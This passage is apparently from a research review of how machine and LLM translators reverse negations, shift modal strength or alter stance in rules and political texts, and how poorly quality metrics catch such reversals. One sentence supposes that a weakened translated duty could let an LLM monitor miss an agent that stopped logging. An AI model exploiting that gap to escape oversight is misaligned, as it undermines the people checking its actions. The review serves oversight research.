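Most rules are in the present tense, where the systems failed on an average of 9.1% of negated modals. Their average reversal rate for these sentences can't be higher than that. The average failure rate drops to 7.2% without two systems that Avramidis and colleagues set aside as well below the state of the art. The two best systems, Tohoku and Huoshan, got all 169 sentences right, but at the usual 95% confidence level, their true failure rate on such sentences could still have been as high as 1.8%. The published scores are split by tense and not by verb, so they can't show how often "muss nicht" was translated as "must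 not".

Online-A, a commercial service that WMT keeps anonymous, had the best 2019 score for modal verbs in the pluperfect, about 76%. In 2020 it scored 15.6%, even though its average across the suite's 14 categories had risen by four points. An update can improve a service overall and still make it worse at translating one construction, so an overseer who has tested a service on rules needs to test it again when the provider changes it.

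### LLM translators in the later editions

*Investigating the Linguistic Performance of Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (Manakhimova, Macketanz and colleagues, 2024) used later versions of the suite to test translation from English into German and Russian. The German part included 3,225 sentences on verb tense, aspect and mood. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 98.4% of them right, GPT-4 got 97.6%, and Tower-70B, a translation model from the company Unbabel, got 91.4%.

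These scores can't measure the improvement since 2020, when scores were much worse, because the translation direction and the sentences are different. They also combine every kind of verb form, so they aren't scores for modal verbs alone. Some LLMs still had trouble with rare tenses. On 52 sentences like "I will have been baking Tim a cake", Tower-70B scored 53.8%, while Claude made no mistakes.

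The 2025 edition is even less useful for studying reversals. *Fine-Grained Evaluation of English-Russian MT in 2025* (Manakhimova, Kulinovskaya et al., 2025) tested ten leading systems, including Claude 4 and GPT-4.1, on 465 difficult English sentences. It required publishable Russian and no longer accepted translations that only conveyed the gist, so a translation could fail because its word order sounded English. The hardest category was multi-word expressions, such as idioms, where the systems averaged 80.4%.

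LLMs' own writing habits might also affect the strength of a translated rule. Hart and colleagues compared English written by LLMs and by people in news-style narratives, answers to questions and short fiction. The LLMs used "should" and "have to" less often than people did, but used more formal or procedural wording, such as "must" and "cannot", at least as often. An LLM translator with the same habit might turn a German recommendation with "sollte" into a requirement. This is only a conjecture, because the study didn't test translation, and a translator has an original sentence to follow.

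### Evidence from legal texts

Law is the closest well-documented parallel to AI policy, since both consist largely of duties, permissions and exceptions. *MILPaC* (Mahapatra, Datta and colleagues, 2023) collected Indian legal texts in English and nine Indian languages. Five law students then rated 1,050 machine translations from English into Hindi, Bengali, Marathi and Tamil, produced by Google, Microsoft and IndicTrans, an academic neural translator. The originals were official question-and-answer booklets about competition law and extracts from Acts of the Indian legislature. The students gave each translation separate scores from 1 to 5 for preserving the meaning, suitability for legal use and fluency.

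On the Acts, IndicTrans averaged at least 4 for meaning in each of the three languages tested, while Google's Marathi translations averaged 1.94. On these texts, every system scored lower for legal suitability than for meaning. The students explained that legal drafting sometimes needs an exact word, so even a good synonym can make a translation unusable.

One published example clearly reverses a clause protecting the chairperson and members of an official body. Under the English clause, neither their pay nor their other terms of service "shall be varied to his disadvantage" after appointment. Microsoft's Hindi version loses the negation in "neither … nor", so the terms *will* change to the member's disadvantage. The student gave the translation 1 out of 5 on all three scales and wrote that the original meaning had "changed completely".

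This is a single case, and the study's totals don't show how many others there were. The students' error categories include mistranslated legal terms, omitted words and punctuation, but not lost negations or altered duties. The table reports omitted words in 0.0% of Microsoft's translations, although this one lost its "neither" and "nor". The scores don't distinguish reversals from other errors either. Google's Marathi version of the same clause kept a negation but garbled what the clause was about, and it also received 1 on every scale.

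LLMs can confuse permission with duty even within one language. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) describes using LLMs to rewrite legal provisions in a logical notation like the one above. In one example, a permission to close a complaint once the consumer agrees became an obligation to close it. The error came from an early version of the prompt and did not recur with later ones. Translating a rule into another language involves the same decision about each "may" and "must", so the wording of the prompt might matter there too.

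The legal texts in these studies concern leases, complaints and Indian statutes, not AI. Applying the results to an AI law or a company's safety policy assumes that translators handle similar wording similarly. That seems reasonable for "shall not" and "neither … nor", but the error rates could be quite different.

A change in strength may matter more when the reader is an automated monitor. *Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025) found that LLMs treat modal expressions such as "must" and "have to" as a strong sign of obligation, even when the context doesn't support it. With weaker wording, the models recognised noticeably fewer obligations, even where there was clearly a duty. If a translation turns "The agent must log every action" into "The agent is expected to log every action", a human reviewer would probably still treat logging as compulsory, but an LLM monitor might not flag an agent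 that stopped logging.

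## How translation changes the stance of a text

A translation can keep every "not" and every "must" and still misrepresent which side of an argument the author takes. In the most direct test so far, Shafiabadi and Yvon examined twelve multilingual models and found none that reliably preserved stance in all the language directions they tried. The errors that can change a stance are often ordinary, such as choosing the wrong sense of a word or losing track of who is speaking.

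### Reversals with the negation intact

Contronyms are words with two opposite senses. "The board sanctioned the deployment" means that the board approved it, while "The board sanctioned the developer" probably means that it punished the developer. The French cognate "sanctionner" nearly always means "to punish" in everyday use. So "Le conseil a sanctionné le déploiement" looks like a faithful translation of the first sentence, but most French readers would think the board was against the deployment. "Oversight" poses a similar problem in texts about AI because it can mean supervision or a failure to notice something.

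Saadany and Orăsan (2021), in *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore*, collected sentiment errors from Twitter's translation service, which ran on Google's system. Native speakers read 1,700 translated tweets and marked those that no longer conveyed the author's feeling. The study traced the errors to missing negations and to mistranslated hashtags, idioms and words with several meanings. One tweet expressed surprise at an "amount of happiness", but the translation changed the happiness to anger.

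The annotators found such errors in 546 of the 1,400 tweets translated out of English, but this isn't a usable error rate because the tweets came from collections made for research on emotion and aggression. The set translated into English contains exactly 150 good and 150 bad translations, which suggests that the researchers chose it for balance. These are neural translations from before LLM translators became common, so they are most useful as examples.

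Machine translation can also misread dialect. Saadany and Orăsan describe a man from the West Bank who posted "good morning" on Facebook in his own dialect. Facebook's translator turned it into "attack them", the authorities' software flagged the post as incitement, and the man was soon arrested. Facebook later apologised.

Irony is harder to translate, because a version that is right word for word can still mislead. Suppose a researcher writes, "Three people will keep the model safe? Yeah, right." A literal German version, "Ja, richtig", means "Yes, correct", so the researcher seems to endorse the plan. A good translator would write something like "Von wegen", which is scornful.

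Machine translation sometimes removes the speaker from a reported statement. *A Commonsense-Infused Language-Agnostic Learning Framework for Enhancing Prediction of Political Polarity* (2022) lists errors in English translations of Slovenian headlines. One headline should read "Počivalšek: Janša left nothing for SMC", where SMC is a political party. The machine mistook the surname Počivalšek for a noun and produced "Resting place: Janša SMC did not leave anything", so the headline no longer attributed the complaint about Janša to another politician. Similarly, if "Critics: the lab hid its results" lost its first word, a reader would take the accusation for the newspaper's own.

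Another headline reported that a man had allegedly shot in self-defence and that a witness disputed this. The machine left the Slovenian word for self-defence, "silobran", untranslated, so an English reader could easily conclude that the witness denied the shooting itself.

Translation can also remove criticism. A headline about a leak of data from 533 million Facebook users became "There are 533 million Facebook users online". A current LLM translator would probably get most of these headlines right.

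Translation can also change a text's stance more subtly, through vocabulary. Comstock, Sharma and Belov (2025), in *Contextual effects of sentiment deployment in human and machine translation*, found that both people and machines move a text's sentiment towards what is usual in the target language. Only machine translation also narrowed the range of meanings, especially among words about knowledge and certainty. If a machine translated both "dubious" and "unfounded" as "uncertain", a harsh review would read like a cautious one.

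*Semantic Label Drift in Cross-Cultural Translation* (2026) reports that translation can change the label a text should receive, particularly on culturally sensitive subjects, and that drawing on an LLM's cultural knowledge can make this worse. The GDELT Project's *When Machine Translation Begins To Encode "Values"* raises the concern that an LLM might editorialise when translating news, whereas older translators attempt any article they receive, however badly.

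### Counting the changes

To measure how often stance changes, researchers can label each text before and after translation and put the results in a grid called a transition matrix. *Stance Drift* uses one with five stances, from "Agree strongly" to "Disagree strongly", but three are enough to show how it works. Suppose that someone translates 300 articles about a proposed AI law, 100 for each stance, with these invented results:

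| Stance of the original | Translation is for | Translation is neutral | Translation is against |
|---|---|---|---|
| For | 90 | 6 | 4 |
| Neutral | 15 | 80 | 5 |
| Against | 10 | 8 | 82 |

The diagonal from top left to bottom right holds the articles that kept their stance. If T_ij is the share of texts with stance i that end up with stance j, and there are k stances, the stance preservation rate is

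SPR = (T_11 + T_22 + … + T_kk) / k

which here is the average of 90%, 80% and 82%, or 84%. Every cell off the diagonal is a shift. The 4 and the 10 in the corners are reversals. The 6 and the 8 are articles that lost their opinion, and the 15 and the 5 are neutral articles that gained one.

This average gives each stance equal weight, but stances are seldom equally common in real documents. The translator reversed 14 of the 300 articles, or 4.7%. If 80% of the originals had been against the law, with 10% for it and 10% neutral, the same translator would have reversed 8.4%. For an overseer reading mostly critical reports, the "against" row is therefore a better guide than the average.

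Shafiabadi and Yvon wanted to know whether such shifts are systematic, and adapted two classical statistical tests to find out. McNemar's test, in its usual form, ignores the texts that kept their stance. If b texts went from "for" to "against" and c went the other way, it calculates

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

A result above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. In the example, b is 4 and c is 10, which gives 2.6, so these 14 reversals are too few to show that the translator leans towards the law. With ten times as many articles and the same percentages, the result would be 25.7 and the lean would be clear.

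Their other test, the two-proportion Z-test, compares overall shares. Articles in favour of the law rose from 100 of the 300 originals (33.3%) to 115 of the 300 translations (38.3%). The z-score is 1.3, below the usual threshold of 1.96, so this rise could also be due to chance.

Both tests measure the net shift in stance. If a translator turned ten supporters into critics and ten critics into supporters, and changed nothing else, both would return zero even though it had misrepresented 20 authors. These errors would hardly affect a measure of average opinion across thousands of articles, but they would mislead someone reading one of the 20.

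Shafiabadi and Yvon first ran the tests on deliberately distorted translations, and the tests responded to different degrees of distortion. They then applied them to the twelve models and found that none reliably preserved stance in every language direction. An overseer therefore can't assume that a model that preserves stance in one language will do so in another. The finding doesn't show how often the models reverse stance, because a model can fall short in only one direction, and a significant result shows that a lean exists but doesn't measure how likely a particular text is to have changed sides.

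### Drift when an LLM writes and reads

*Stance Drift* tests how LLMs write and read arguments, not how they translate. It mentions translation only in a statistic about how people use ChatGPT at work. In the experiments, an LLM receives a proposition, such as "We should increase fuel tax", and one of the five stances, then writes an argument of up to 100 words. In a separate call, the same LLM reads the argument without seeing the instructions and chooses which stance it expresses. The researchers repeated this 100 times for each stance on 112 propositions, using nine models.

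No model preserved more than 70% of stances under the default settings, but for most of them the most common error was a change in the strength of the opinion. GPT-5.4 preserved 59.3% of stances, turned a moderate opinion into a strong one on the same side in another 32.8% of cases, and reversed only 1.8%. Excluding neutral texts, which can't be reversed, its reversal rate was a little over 2%. The other models' reversal rates ranged from 0.5% for GPT-4.1 to 18.0% for the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo.

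These averages include some very bad cases. When the researchers told GPT-5.4 to agree that "The use of AI should be abandoned", all 20 of the arguments shown to human readers came across as disagreeing. The researchers also noticed that models had trouble with arguments full of negations and with propositions containing words like "ban", and sometimes mistook cautious support for opposition. An LLM translator might likewise mistake a writer who supports a rule but admits its drawbacks for an opponent, though this experiment can't show it.

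The reading half of the experiment is more relevant here because studies of translated text may use an LLM to label stance. Nine people each labelled 100 arguments on the proposition about abandoning AI, and a person's label matched the group's majority 74.3% of the time. GPT-5.4's label matched it 47.2% of the time. The comparison slightly favours the people because their own votes helped to form the majority, but the gap is large. Some of the stance changes in an automated count will therefore be labelling mistakes, and the translations may be accurate.

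### Speeches in the European Parliament

In *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs*, Lerner and Yvon (2025) asked whether LLMs translate some politicians worse than others. They collected European Parliament speeches from 2009 to 2011, with each sentence in 21 languages and labeled with the speaker's political group. Five open models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, then translated 23,386 sentences from 2011 in all 420 directions.

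Lerner and Yvon compared the machine translations with human translations using two automatic scores. sBLEU measures how many words and phrases the translations share, and COMET uses a program trained to predict translation quality. Neither score is reliably comparable across language pairs, so Lerner and Yvon ranked the eight political groups within each pair, from 7 points for the best-translated group to 0 for the worst. They then averaged each group's points over all 420 pairs. If a model translated every group equally well, each would average 3.5.

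Their follow-up, Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, looked for an explanation in how improbable the models find each group's speeches. The usual measure is perplexity. For a text t of L tokens, to which the model assigns the probability P(t),

perplexity = 2^(−(1/L) log₂ P(t))

A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions of the next token are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. The table combines both studies' figures for the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B. Its perplexity is that of the base version, which the developer had not yet trained to follow instructions.

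| Political group | Points by sBLEU | Points by COMET | sBLEU score into English | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Left/Nordic Green Left | 1.06 | 0.34 | 39.8 | 19.7 |
| Socialists and Democrats | 5.08 | 5.47 | 41.6 | 17.7 |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | 3.81 | 1.06 | 39.9 | 21.0 |
| Liberals and Democrats | 4.73 | 5.16 | 41.1 | 20.6 |
| European People's Party (centre-right) | 4.65 | 5.81 | 41.3 | 17.8 |
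| Conservatives and Reformists | 3.33 | 4.32 | 40.1 | 21.6 |
| Europe of Freedom and Democracy | 3.33 | 3.44 | 41.5 | 17.9 |
| Members outside any group | 2.00 | 2.40 | 39.8 | 21.7 |

The United Left came last or nearly last on both scores in all five models, and members outside any group also did badly. The large centre-left and centre-right groups and the liberals did best. The Greens were about average by sBLEU but close to the bottom by COMET.

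The points make the differences look bigger than they are because a ranking records only the order, as Lerner and Yvon acknowledge. In translations into English, the best and worst groups are 1.8 sBLEU points apart. For the other target languages, the gap ranges from 0.9 sBLEU points for Romanian to 3.7 for German. The speaker's language makes a much larger difference, with the same model averaging 33.2 into English from Lithuanian and 48.7 from Spanish. Part of the difference between groups comes from the subjects they talk about, though Lerner and Yvon found that party had an effect of its own.

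None of this shows that the models reversed anyone's stance. The collection includes the sentence "In Europe, we have freedom of the press", which a human translated into French as "En Europe la presse est libre". A machine translation that read "Nous avons la liberté de la presse en Europe" would share fewer words with the human version but still be correct, while "En Europe la presse n'est pas libre" would share nearly all of its words and mean the opposite. A group with low scores could therefore have had every opinion translated correctly, in slightly odd wording. Lerner and Yvon want human judges to confirm the results before anyone acts on them. Even human translations are an imperfect standard for stance, because people also alter it when they translate news, which is the subject of *Modifying stance in media translation* (Milashchenko and Pavlina, 2025).

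The proposed explanation is that a model seldom produces text to which it assigns a low probability, so when the correct translation of a speech is improbable, the model tends to write something else and score worse. The 2026 study found similar political patterns in party manifestos and national parliaments, across 36 languages in all. On a ranking scale from 0 to 4, manifestos in ten languages averaged 0.4 to 0.8 for nationalist and radical-right parties, depending on the model, and 3.0 to 3.3 for social democrats. Training a model to follow instructions hardly changed the order, so Lerner and Yvon attribute the differences to the text on which the models were first trained.

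Groups with higher perplexity tended to get worse translations in all five models, with correlations between −0.26 and −0.95. But with only eight groups, a correlation has to reach about 0.74 in size to pass the usual 95% standard, and fewer than half of them did. The table also contains clear exceptions. For example, the liberals' speeches have a higher perplexity than the United Left's, but their translations score much better.

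This explanation would be relevant to stance if translators sometimes replaced an unusual opinion with a more common one. This is a reasonable concern, but neither study tests for it.

### Whether small changes in wording matter

Small shifts in wording may rarely change a stance label, and *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* depends on this assumption. For seven disputes between countries with different languages, the researchers machine-translated their questions into both languages, put them to seven LLMs and translated the answers into English for another LLM to label. In 36.7% of cases, a model's answers favoured opposite sides in the two languages. GPT-4o-mini's answers, for example, supported Greece's claims in the Aegean when the question was in Greek and Türkiye's when it was in Turkish. The researchers suggest that text in each language tends to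 favour that country's side and that the models absorbed this in training.

Translation errors are a rival explanation, and one of the study's sample questions contains one. In English, the question is which side "is justified" in the conflict between Russia and Ukraine, and the Ukrainian version has the same meaning. The Russian version has "выступила" in place of "justified", so the models were answering a different question in Russian, roughly which side "came forward" in the conflict.

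The mistake did no visible harm. All seven models supported Ukraine in both languages, as they had in English. This supports the researchers' assumption only weakly, because they asked each question in three wordings and took the majority answer, so the answers to two good translations could have overridden the answer to a bad one.

Other evidence suggests that serious changes are uncommon. *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (2025) had native speakers rate 100 machine-translated documents each in Chinese and Japanese, half containing stereotypes and half contradicting them. For faithfulness, 90% of the Chinese ratings and 79% of the Japanese were the top grade, and about 4% in either language were in the bottom two of the four grades. According to the paper, however, the raters saw only the translations, so they would have had trouble spotting a fluent translation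 that reversed the meaning. In *XNLIeu*, translators corrected machine-translated Basque sentences, and the most common damage was that a statement that had followed from another, or contradicted it, no longer had any clear bearing on it. Errors that blur a text's meaning may well be more common than errors that reverse it.

*Measuring Sentiment Bias in Machine Translation* (Hartung, Herygers and colleagues, 2023) compared three open translators across five languages and found shifts in sentiment, but none consistent enough to call a bias. This result would be equally likely if translators rarely changed a text's sentiment or if they changed it often but in both directions.

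Lerner and Yvon are more concerned about the risk. In both of their papers, they warn that translation errors that change a text's stance could distort surveys that ask LLMs machine-translated political questions. They cite Shafiabadi and Yvon for this, so Yvon co-wrote both the warning and the source cited for it.

Researchers can test the assumption. *Lost in Translation* (2026), a study of social bias in LLMs, measured how far each model's scores moved when the English test items were reworded but stayed in English. The researchers reworded the items by translating them into German, Finnish or Japanese and back, and had an LLM rewrite 100 of them directly. They call the resulting movement in scores the noise floor and use it to judge the size of a gap between two languages. To test whether a gap was real, they calculated the change in score for each item, flipped the signs of those changes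 at random 20,000 times and counted how often the average was as large as the one they had observed.

A similar noise floor would help with the political questions, since wording affects some answers even in English. Across three English versions of each question, Mistral changed its stance on 11 of 24 issues, while GPT-5 changed on only one. If GPT-5 changes its stance between Greek and Turkish, wording is therefore a less likely cause, unless the translator changed the question's meaning. But even a carefully measured noise floor is an average, and one reversed answer in 200 would barely change it. That error is tolerable in a study of overall opinion but too serious for a reviewer who has to act on that one answer.

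## Whether translation quality scores register a reversal

Automatic quality scores often fall only slightly when a translation omits a "not", and the oldest kind can be higher for a reversed sentence than for a correct paraphrase. LLM judges now match human ratings much better than earlier programs did. But reversals are so rare in the translations people rate that a program can match the ratings well and still miss reversals.

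There are three kinds of translation quality scores. Some count the words a translation shares with a reference translation, and others use a neural network to compare the two. Quality estimation (QE) scores a translation without a reference, which overseers usually don't have.

| Program | What goes in | What it learned to predict | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | translation, reference | nothing, it only counts matches | 0 to 1, higher is better |
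| COMET-22 | original, translation, reference | human quality ratings | roughly 0 to 1, higher is better |
| MetricX-25 | original, translation, sometimes a reference | human ratings and error penalties | 0 to 25, lower is better |
| CometKiwi | original, translation | human quality ratings | 0 to 1, higher is better |
| LLM judge | original, translation, a prompt | no training on ratings needed | whatever the prompt asks for, often 0 to 100 |

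### Counting shared words

BLEU finds the share of a translation's words that also occur in the reference (p₁), then does the same for sequences of two, three and four words (p₂ to p₄). It combines them as

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP, the brevity penalty, is 1 unless the translation is shorter than the reference. In that case it is e^(1 − r/c), where r and c are the word counts of the reference and the translation.

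The example reference is "The operator must not disable the safety log". The table gives scores for two wrong translations and two correct ones, with full stops ignored.

| Translation | Correct? | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BP | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator must disable the safety log | No | 7/7 | 5/6 | 3/5 | 1/4 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| The operator need not disable the safety log | No | 7/8 | 5/7 | 3/6 | 2/5 | 1 | 0.59 |
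| The operator must never disable the safety log | Yes | 7/8 | 5/7 | 3/6 | 1/5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| The operator is not allowed to switch off the safety log | Yes | 6/11 | 3/10 | 1/9 | 0/8 | 1 | 0 |

Both wrong translations score higher than both correct ones. The reversed rule keeps every word of the reference except "not", so it loses points only for the word sequences that contained "not" and for being one word short. The last translation means the same as the reference but shares no four-word sequence with it. That makes one factor in the product zero, so the whole score is zero.

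Evaluators often smooth the score by replacing the zero with a small number. With the BLEU smoothing used in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025), the last translation scores 0.18, about a third of the reversed rule's score.

BLEU works better on whole test sets, where unlucky wording in some sentences averages out. But a reversal also lowers the score less in a longer text. A 40-word sentence that matches its reference except for a "not" missing from the middle scores 0.93.

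### What learned scores learn

COMET-22 converts the original, the translation and the reference into lists of numbers that represent their content, then uses these to predict the rating a person would give. It was trained on ratings from the WMT competitions of 2017 to 2019 and one other collection. CometKiwi was trained on the same data but compares the translation only with the original. MetricX-25 is Google's Gemma 3 language model, further trained on ratings made between 2015 and 2023.

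These programs can score "not allowed to switch off" as close to "must not disable", but they may still give nearly the same score when the "not" disappears, because sentences that differ by one word tend to produce similar lists of numbers. The language models behind early learned metrics also gave negation too little weight. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (Anschütz, Lozano and Groh, 2023) describes a test in which the model BERT had to fill in a missing category. Adding "not" did not change its answers, as if "fish" correctly completed both "A trout is a" and "A trout is not a".

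The human ratings are part of the problem too. One common scheme, MQM, generally deducts 5 points for a major error and 1 for a minor one. A paragraph whose only error is a reversed prohibition therefore gets the same rating as one with five awkward phrases. Even a program that predicted MQM ratings perfectly would give both paragraphs the same score.

Raters also disagree. For *Hy-MT3* (2026), Tencent's Hunyuan team had ten professional annotators score the same 651 translations between English and Chinese from 0 to 100. The standard deviation of the ten scores for each translation averaged 15.6 points, so a score lowered by 15 points because of a reversal would be hard to distinguish from a strict rater's score.

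Finally, the training data contains few negation errors. The rates that Hossain and colleagues found in WMT data from 2018 and 2019 imply that very roughly 0.3% to 3.4% of all translations had a serious negation error, and much of COMET-22's training data comes from those years. If 1% of the examples contain a negation error and raters take off 50 points for each, a program that ignored negation completely would be off by an extra half point on average, and training does little to correct an error that small.

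A small edit can still change a score a lot. Lavie and colleagues report on GAMBIT+, a test with pairs of translations that differ only in the gender of an occupation and the words that agree with it. The two versions should score almost the same, but one variant of COMET gave them normalised scores that differed by over 70% on average. The gap was under 4% for several other programs. So the size of an edit doesn't determine how much a learned score changes, and developers have to test negation separately.

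### Scoring without a reference

A dropped "not" is a small omission, and older QE programs are generally weak at detecting omissions. *M²PO* (2025) tested several programs on HalOmi, a collection of translations with invented or missing content. When the test included omissions, performance fell by 11.6 points for KIWI-XXL, a larger relative of CometKiwi, and by 10.8 points for xCOMET, a version of COMET that also marks errors. A check that used an LLM to assess how much of the original the translation covered lost only 0.5 points when the test included partial errors.

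SEGALE-QE, a program in the 2025 WMT task, deals with omissions by matching each sentence of the translation to a sentence of the original. Any sentence without a match gets the worst possible score, 25. This should help when a whole sentence disappears, but a sentence that has only lost its "not" still has a match.

LLM judges differ from the other programs in that a developer can tell them in words what to look for. An early one, GEMBA, prompted GPT models for a quality score. TransRubric, the Hunyuan team's judge, first lists each problem with its type and severity, then gives a score from 0 to 100. The list is probably more useful to an overseer than the score, because an entry such as "major accuracy error in the second sentence" shows where to look.

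The prompt could also ask about polarity directly. If it asks only for an overall score, it doesn't specify how much more the LLM judge should penalize a lost "not" than a clumsy phrase. In their negation study, Nguyen and colleagues used an LLM to label each translation's polarity. They also calculated COMET and CometKiwi scores, but used them only for overall quality because earlier research had found that such scores misjudge polarity.

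### Challenge sets for negation and other errors

A challenge set is a collection of examples built to test particular weaknesses. *ACES* (Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou, 2022) presents one with 36,476 examples in 146 language pairs, covering 68 kinds of difficulty. Each example has an original, a reference and two translations, one better in some respect. A metric passes if it scores the better translation higher.

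To create omissions, Amrhein and colleagues deleted phrases from the original texts and machine-translated both the full and shortened versions. In one pair, the full translation offers a choice between a Danube cruise and a boat trip on the Erie Canal. The translation of the shortened version has only "a cruise or boat ride along the Erie Canal", which is fluent but moves the cruise from the Danube to the Erie Canal.

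Other examples test whether a metric uses the original. In one, a German question about the meaning of "Brühe" has the English reference "What does 'stock' mean?" The metric has to score "vegetable stock" above "penny stock", and only the German word shows which is correct. The same could happen with a reversal. If the reference says that the board "sanctioned" a deployment, a metric that relies on the reference has no basis for choosing between "approved" and "punished". Amrhein and colleagues recommended that developers give more weight to the original and less to overlap with the reference.

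DEMETR, which Karpinska and colleagues published in 2022, tests negation directly. It makes one change to an English translation and measures how far a metric's score drops, on a scale where 1 is the drop for an empty translation. Anschütz and colleagues used it to compare BLEURT-20, a learned metric that needs a reference translation, with NegBLEURT, a version of BLEURT they had trained on negation.

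| Change to the translation | BLEURT-20 | NegBLEURT |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced by an unrelated translation | 0.81 | 1.64 |
| Words shuffled | 0.46 | 0.05 |
| Name replaced by another name | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Negation changed | 0.15 | 0.93 |
| Word replaced by its opposite | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Whole sentence in lower case | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Word misspelled | 0.06 | 0.28 |

BLEURT-20 deducted about as much for an antonym as for missing capital letters. In a separate example, it gave 0.67 out of 1 to a sentence that had been both paraphrased and negated.

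To train NegBLEURT, Anschütz and colleagues collected pairs of contradictory sentences and created more with a program that adds or removes "not". They labelled these pairs 0 and added an equal number of correct paraphrases labelled 1. Together, these pairs made up 88% of the training data, and the rest was rated translations from WMT. NegBLEURT's penalty for a changed negation was six times BLEURT-20's, so suitable training data could largely fix the weakness.

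NegBLEURT's scores barely changed when words were shuffled, a fault it shared with the very small version of BLEURT it started from. That matters for errors of scope, because rearranging the same words can reverse an instruction. NegBLEURT also compares English with English, so it could check a back-translation against an English original but couldn't check the French version itself.

These results from 2022 and 2023 are now dated, and later tests have mostly looked at other errors. Quinjica, Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?*, made 1,031 pairs of translations that differed by a single error, such as a missing subject or a wrong tense. None of their eight error types was a lost negation. They also made 334 pairs that differed only in harmless ways, which a good metric should ignore. Every metric they tested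 had blind spots, and MetricX-24 did best overall.

### The WMT evaluations of 2025 and 2026

For the 2025 WMT task, Lavie and colleagues compared scores from 48 programs with human ratings in 16 language pairs. They measured how well each program agreed with people about which translation systems were better, and how often it ranked two translations of the same passage in the same order as a human rater. The table gives averages for the 14 language pairs that had reference translations.

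| Program | Uses a reference | Ranking systems | Ranking translations of one passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| Claude 4 | No | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| BLEU | Yes | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| MetricX-25, reference version | Yes | 0.727 | 0.539 |
| COMET-22 | Yes | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| MetricX-25, QE version | No | 0.681 | 0.524 |
| Sentinel-cand | No | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| CometKiwi | No | 0.526 | 0.484 |

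LLM judges were the best at ranking translation systems but did worse than BLEU on single passages. Lavie and colleagues call this surprising and don't have a full explanation. They had chosen the texts for their difficulty, and the passages were whole paragraphs rather than single sentences.

Sentinel-cand is a control program that is given only the translation, with nothing to compare it to, so a reversal could affect its score only if it happened to sound odd. Yet its scores matched human ratings slightly better than CometKiwi's did on both measures. Agreement with human ratings is therefore weak evidence that a program's scores would register a missing "not".

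CometKiwi may have performed poorly partly because the tested version dates from 2022. *Large Language Models as Annotators for Machine Translation Quality Estimation* (2026) describes QE programs of this type as on a par with metrics that use a reference. The two MetricX-25 versions are nearly on a par with each other, but CometKiwi and COMET-22 are not.

Another possible cause is that some developers train their translators to score well on COMET. When Lavie and colleagues left out the translators most likely to have been trained this way, COMET-22's agreement on systems rose from 0.709 to 0.770. They warn against evaluating a translator with a metric that played any part in its training. An overseer has particular reason to follow this advice, because training a translator to raise a score that hardly registers negation does little to correct it for dropping a negation.

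The 2025 task also had four challenge sets, though none tested negation. In one, CoDrift, programs including CometKiwi and MetricX often gave high scores to translations that began faithfully and then drifted into fluent but irrelevant text.

In 2026, LLM judges also took the lead on single passages. *Hy-MT3* reproduces official results for eight translation directions. WMT now measured how closely differences in a program's scores tracked differences in human scores, so the figures aren't comparable with those from 2025. Without using a reference, Gemini 3.6 Flash reached 0.736 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.735, compared with 0.610 for COMET-22 and 0.426 for CometKiwi. The Hunyuan team's TransRubric, which ran on Gemini 3.6 Flash, scored 0.744.

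The best programs for scoring translations no longer need a reference translation, which is good news for overseers. But WMT (2026) ranks these programs by how well their scores correlate with human ones, and a few missed reversals among thousands of passages would hardly change the correlation. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) found that on some tasks LLMs agreed with human annotators as well as the annotators agreed with each other, but that agreement varied substantially between language pairs and subject areas.

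### Ranking translations and raising an alarm

Most of these evaluations test whether a program puts translations in the right order. An overseer usually has just one translation and needs to know whether to trust it, which means choosing a threshold and treating any score below it as an alarm. A program can be excellent at ranking and still fail at this, as these invented scores show:

| Original | Score of correct translation | Score of reversed translation |
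|---|---|---|
| Short rule | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Rule with a technical term | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Long clause with exceptions | 0.70 | 0.64 |

The correct translation scores higher than the reversed one every time, so the program would get full marks on a challenge set like ACES. But a threshold of 0.75 would catch only one of the three reversals and also flag the correct translation of the long clause. Catching all three would require a threshold above 0.85, which would flag two of the three correct translations.

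Real scores vary with the material in much the same way. Thellmann, Stadler and Färber (2026), in *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks*, used xCOMET without reference translations to score tests for AI models that had been machine-translated into 20 languages. The median score in each language was 0.97 to 0.98 for ARC, a set of short exam questions, and 0.42 to 0.65 for HellaSwag, in which a model has to choose the best continuation of a text. Longer translations tended to score lower, most strongly in HellaSwag. A threshold of 0.7 would flag more than half of HellaSwag in every language, whereas a typical ARC translation could score 0.25 lower and still pass.

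Lavie and colleagues directly tested how well programs raise alarms about catastrophic translations, defined as those a person had scored below 10 out of 100. They gave each program the alarm threshold that worked best for it, which is generous because finding that threshold requires knowing which translations were catastrophic. They measured success with F1, which combines the share of alarms that were right with the share of catastrophic translations that the program caught.

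For English to Serbian, GPT-4.1 had an F1 of 74%, CometKiwi 55% and BLEU 18%, while a second human rater reached 86%. But a critical problem in the Serbian translations was that translators used the wrong alphabet, which is much easier to detect than a missing "not". For English to Russian, the best programs reached 16%. CometKiwi got 13%, as did a control program that saw only the English original. The second human rater also got 13%, so the raters seldom agreed on which Russian translations were catastrophic.

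Programs that mark errors inside a translation also did poorly in 2025. On the main measure, the best had an average F1 of 13.5%, compared with 47.5% for a second human annotator. This measure counts the characters that a program marks, so it suits wrong words better than missing ones. One team had its LLM insert an empty tag at each suspected omission.

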